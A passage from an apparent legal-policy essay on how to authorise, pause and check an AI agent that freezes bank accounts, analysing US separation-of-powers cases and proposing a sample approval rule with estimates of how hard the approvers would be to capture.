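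In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto". The court treated the House's action as legislation because it changed the rights of people outside Congress. Legislation must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. The Constitution lets one house act alone in only four matters: the House starts impeachments, and the Senate tries them, approves appointments and approves treaties. The court accepted that its rule could be clumsy and slow, but held that efficiency could not justify skipping the required steps.

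Giving a congressional committee a vote on order 17 would almost certainly fail for the same reason. Justice Lewis Powell preferred a narrower ground, that Congress had taken over a court's job by deciding whether a particular person met a legal test. His reasoning is also useful outside the United States. Six people lost their right to stay because of a list that most of the legislators voting on it had never seen, and a legislature asked to approve 400 names might give them no more attention.

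In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not control an official who executes the law. The case concerned a 1985 law that required automatic spending cuts when the federal deficit exceeded a limit. The comptroller general, who headed Congress's audit office, specified the cuts, and the president had to order them unchanged. The court found that Congress controlled the comptroller general because it could dismiss him, agreeing with the lower court that an official must fear and obey whoever can remove him.

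After *Slaughter*, a commissioner who approved freezes would probably have the same reason to obey the president. Of the possible approvers, only a federal judge with life tenure cannot be dismissed by the president or by an ordinary vote of Congress.

The Constitution confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so they can't give general advice on whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Courts usually hear from two opposing sides, but judges have long issued warrants after hearing only from the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* suggests that the limit may be looser for courts that approve surveillance, because their work resembles issuing warrants. An order against 400 identified accounts, with evidence about each, looks much like a warrant, but approval of a whole programme without facts about individuals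 is harder to defend.

| Design | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|
| A congressional committee approves each freeze | Fails under *Chadha* |
| Either house can cancel a freeze by resolution | Fails under *Chadha* |
| An official whom Congress can dismiss approves each freeze | Fails under *Bowsher* |
| An official whom the president can dismiss approves each freeze | Survives, but adds little independence |
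| A court approves each freeze of identified accounts | Probably survives |
| A court approves the AI system in general | Doubtful |
| Congress approves the system by an ordinary law | Survives |

O'Keefe's proposal survives *Chadha* because Congress would use ordinary legislation. The proposal is stronger if approvals expire. Once Congress has approved a system permanently, withdrawing approval takes a new law, which the president can veto. If the approval lapses after two years, either house can end it by declining to pass a renewal. This gives Congress much of the control that *Chadha* denied it, although it has to wait for the expiry date.

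Drafters also need to plan for a court invalidating part of the law. In *Chadha*, the court struck down the legislative veto but left the attorney general's power in place, so the executive kept the power without the check. The 1985 budget law had a fallback in case the comptroller general's role was held invalid. A joint committee would have five days to report a resolution, and both houses would then vote on it without amendments before it went to the president. A law on AI agents could use a similar fast procedure for deployments. It should also end the agent's authority to freeze accounts if a court invalidates one of the required approvals.

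### Starting and stopping

Some systems require several parties to start an act but let a single party stop it, as when one Minuteman crew inhibits another crew's launch command. A wrongful act then goes ahead only if nobody with the power to stop it does so.

For an act that continues over time, letting any one authority stop it amounts to requiring unanimity. Under 2-of-3, the minister and the court could freeze the 400 accounts over the committee's objection. If the committee could release them the next morning, the freeze would last only as long as all three accepted it, and one captured authority could end every proper freeze. For an instant act, such as a payment abroad, a right to stop is useless unless the gate delays the act.

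Stopping can also do harm directly. The Antideficiency Act acts as a legal off switch by requiring agencies to stop unfunded operations during a shutdown. In 2025 the shutdown threatened soldiers' pay and led to a court battle over reserves for food stamps. If an AI agent paid pensions, anyone who could switch it off could leave pensioners without money.

An agent that freezes accounts is safer to stop, but only if its designer decides exactly which functions stop. If it halts partway through an order covering several accounts, the owners of the remaining accounts may hear about the freeze and move their money. If the same agent also unfreezes accounts, innocent people stay locked out while it is off.

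The power to stop the agent should therefore cover new freezes, leave releases running, and expire after a set time. One authority might pause the agent for seven days, but a second would have to agree to extend the pause. A captured authority could then cause a week's delay but not a permanent shutdown, and trained staff could prepare urgent orders in the meantime. In the United States, a congressional committee couldn't have even this power, because its pause would be another legislative veto.

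### A rule for the 400 accounts

In the running example, the legislature should pass a law approving the agent and the class of freezes, and leave individual orders to the executive and the courts. A chief prosecutor can replace the committee as an approver, so that a minister can't protect a friend by refusing to act.

| Part of the rule | Provision |
|---|---|
| Deployment | A law authorises the agent to prepare fraud-related freezes for two years |
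| Approvers | The minister, the chief prosecutor and a panel of three judges drawn by lot from 15 |
| Qualified sets | Any two of the three judges, plus either the minister or the prosecutor |
| Expiry | An unused approval lapses after 48 hours, and a freeze after six months |
| Emergency hold | The minister or the prosecutor, plus either of two duty judges, can block large outgoing payments for three days |
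| Confirmation | The accounts reopen after three days unless a qualified set approves a full freeze |
| Substitutes | The law names one deputy for the minister and one for the prosecutor, and the court draws another judge if one is unavailable |
| Pause | The minister, the prosecutor or the court's president can stop new freezes for seven days |

The agent sends every approver the full order, the underlying records, and a list of people it left out who met the same criteria. Court staff compare the 400 account numbers with the banks' records. The court should also hear a lawyer argue against large or unusual orders, since the account holders can't be present without learning of the freeze. American surveillance courts similarly must normally appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a novel or significant legal question (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

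**Judges.** Drawing the panel by lot makes it harder to capture. If an attacker has captured two of the 15 judges, the chance that both join the panel is 13 in 455, or about 3%. If he has captured three, the chance that at least two join it is about 8%. But an attacker with two captured judges who could try 20 different panels would have about a 44% chance of getting both onto at least one of them. So a refused order, or a new one with mostly the same names, must return to the same panel. The court has to run the draw, because a minister who ran it could choose the judges.

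During an emergency hold, people can still use the account to pay rent and wages and to buy food and legal help. The two duty judges can't sit on the panel that decides whether to confirm the hold, so nobody reviews their own decision. The minister and the prosecutor can't hold the same account again within 90 days without the panel's approval, because otherwise they could keep it frozen indefinitely with a series of three-day holds.

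A freeze expires after six months unless a qualified set approves its renewal. The government must apply for renewal 30 days before the freeze expires. If the court hasn't decided by the expiry date, the freeze continues for up to 14 days, so that one sudden vacancy doesn't release the money.

A deputy can substitute for the principal only when the principal is unreachable or the office is vacant, and never after the principal has refused. Nobody can fill two of the positions. American surveillance law also names substitutes. The deputy attorney general or a designated assistant attorney general can approve an application in place of the attorney general.

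Every order goes into a public numbered record, and each bank checks the approvals and account numbers against it. The record can show only a coded digest of the order until the banks have carried it out, so that the suspect isn't warned.

| Who is captured | What they can impose | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Nothing | Nothing, beyond a seven-day pause |
| Minister and prosecutor | Nothing | Every freeze and hold |
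| Minister and one duty judge | A three-day hold | Nothing, beyond a seven-day pause |
| One panel judge | Nothing | Nothing |
| Two panel judges | Nothing | The freeze before their panel |
| Minister and two panel judges | A six-month freeze | The freeze before their panel |

Someone would have to capture three approvers to force a six-month freeze and two to block one. In the United States, the treasury secretary and the attorney general would most likely fill the first two positions, and the president can dismiss both. The president could therefore block every freeze, but would still need two judges to impose one.

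Honest mistakes reduce the margin. Suppose each honest judge approves one wrongful order in ten. With a captured minister and three honest judges, 2.8% of wrongful orders get through. If one of the judges is captured as well, a mistake by either of the other two is enough, and the figure rises to 19%.

The rule fails if false evidence deceives the whole panel, or if an attacker controls the public record and can forge its entries. It also can't stop two captured approvers from imposing a three-day hold just before an election. Requiring two duty judges would make that harder, but a fraudster could then move money out of the country if one judge didn't answer the phone.

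A party that controls the legislature and the executive can repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly, by passing a law, before its minister could freeze the donors' accounts alone.
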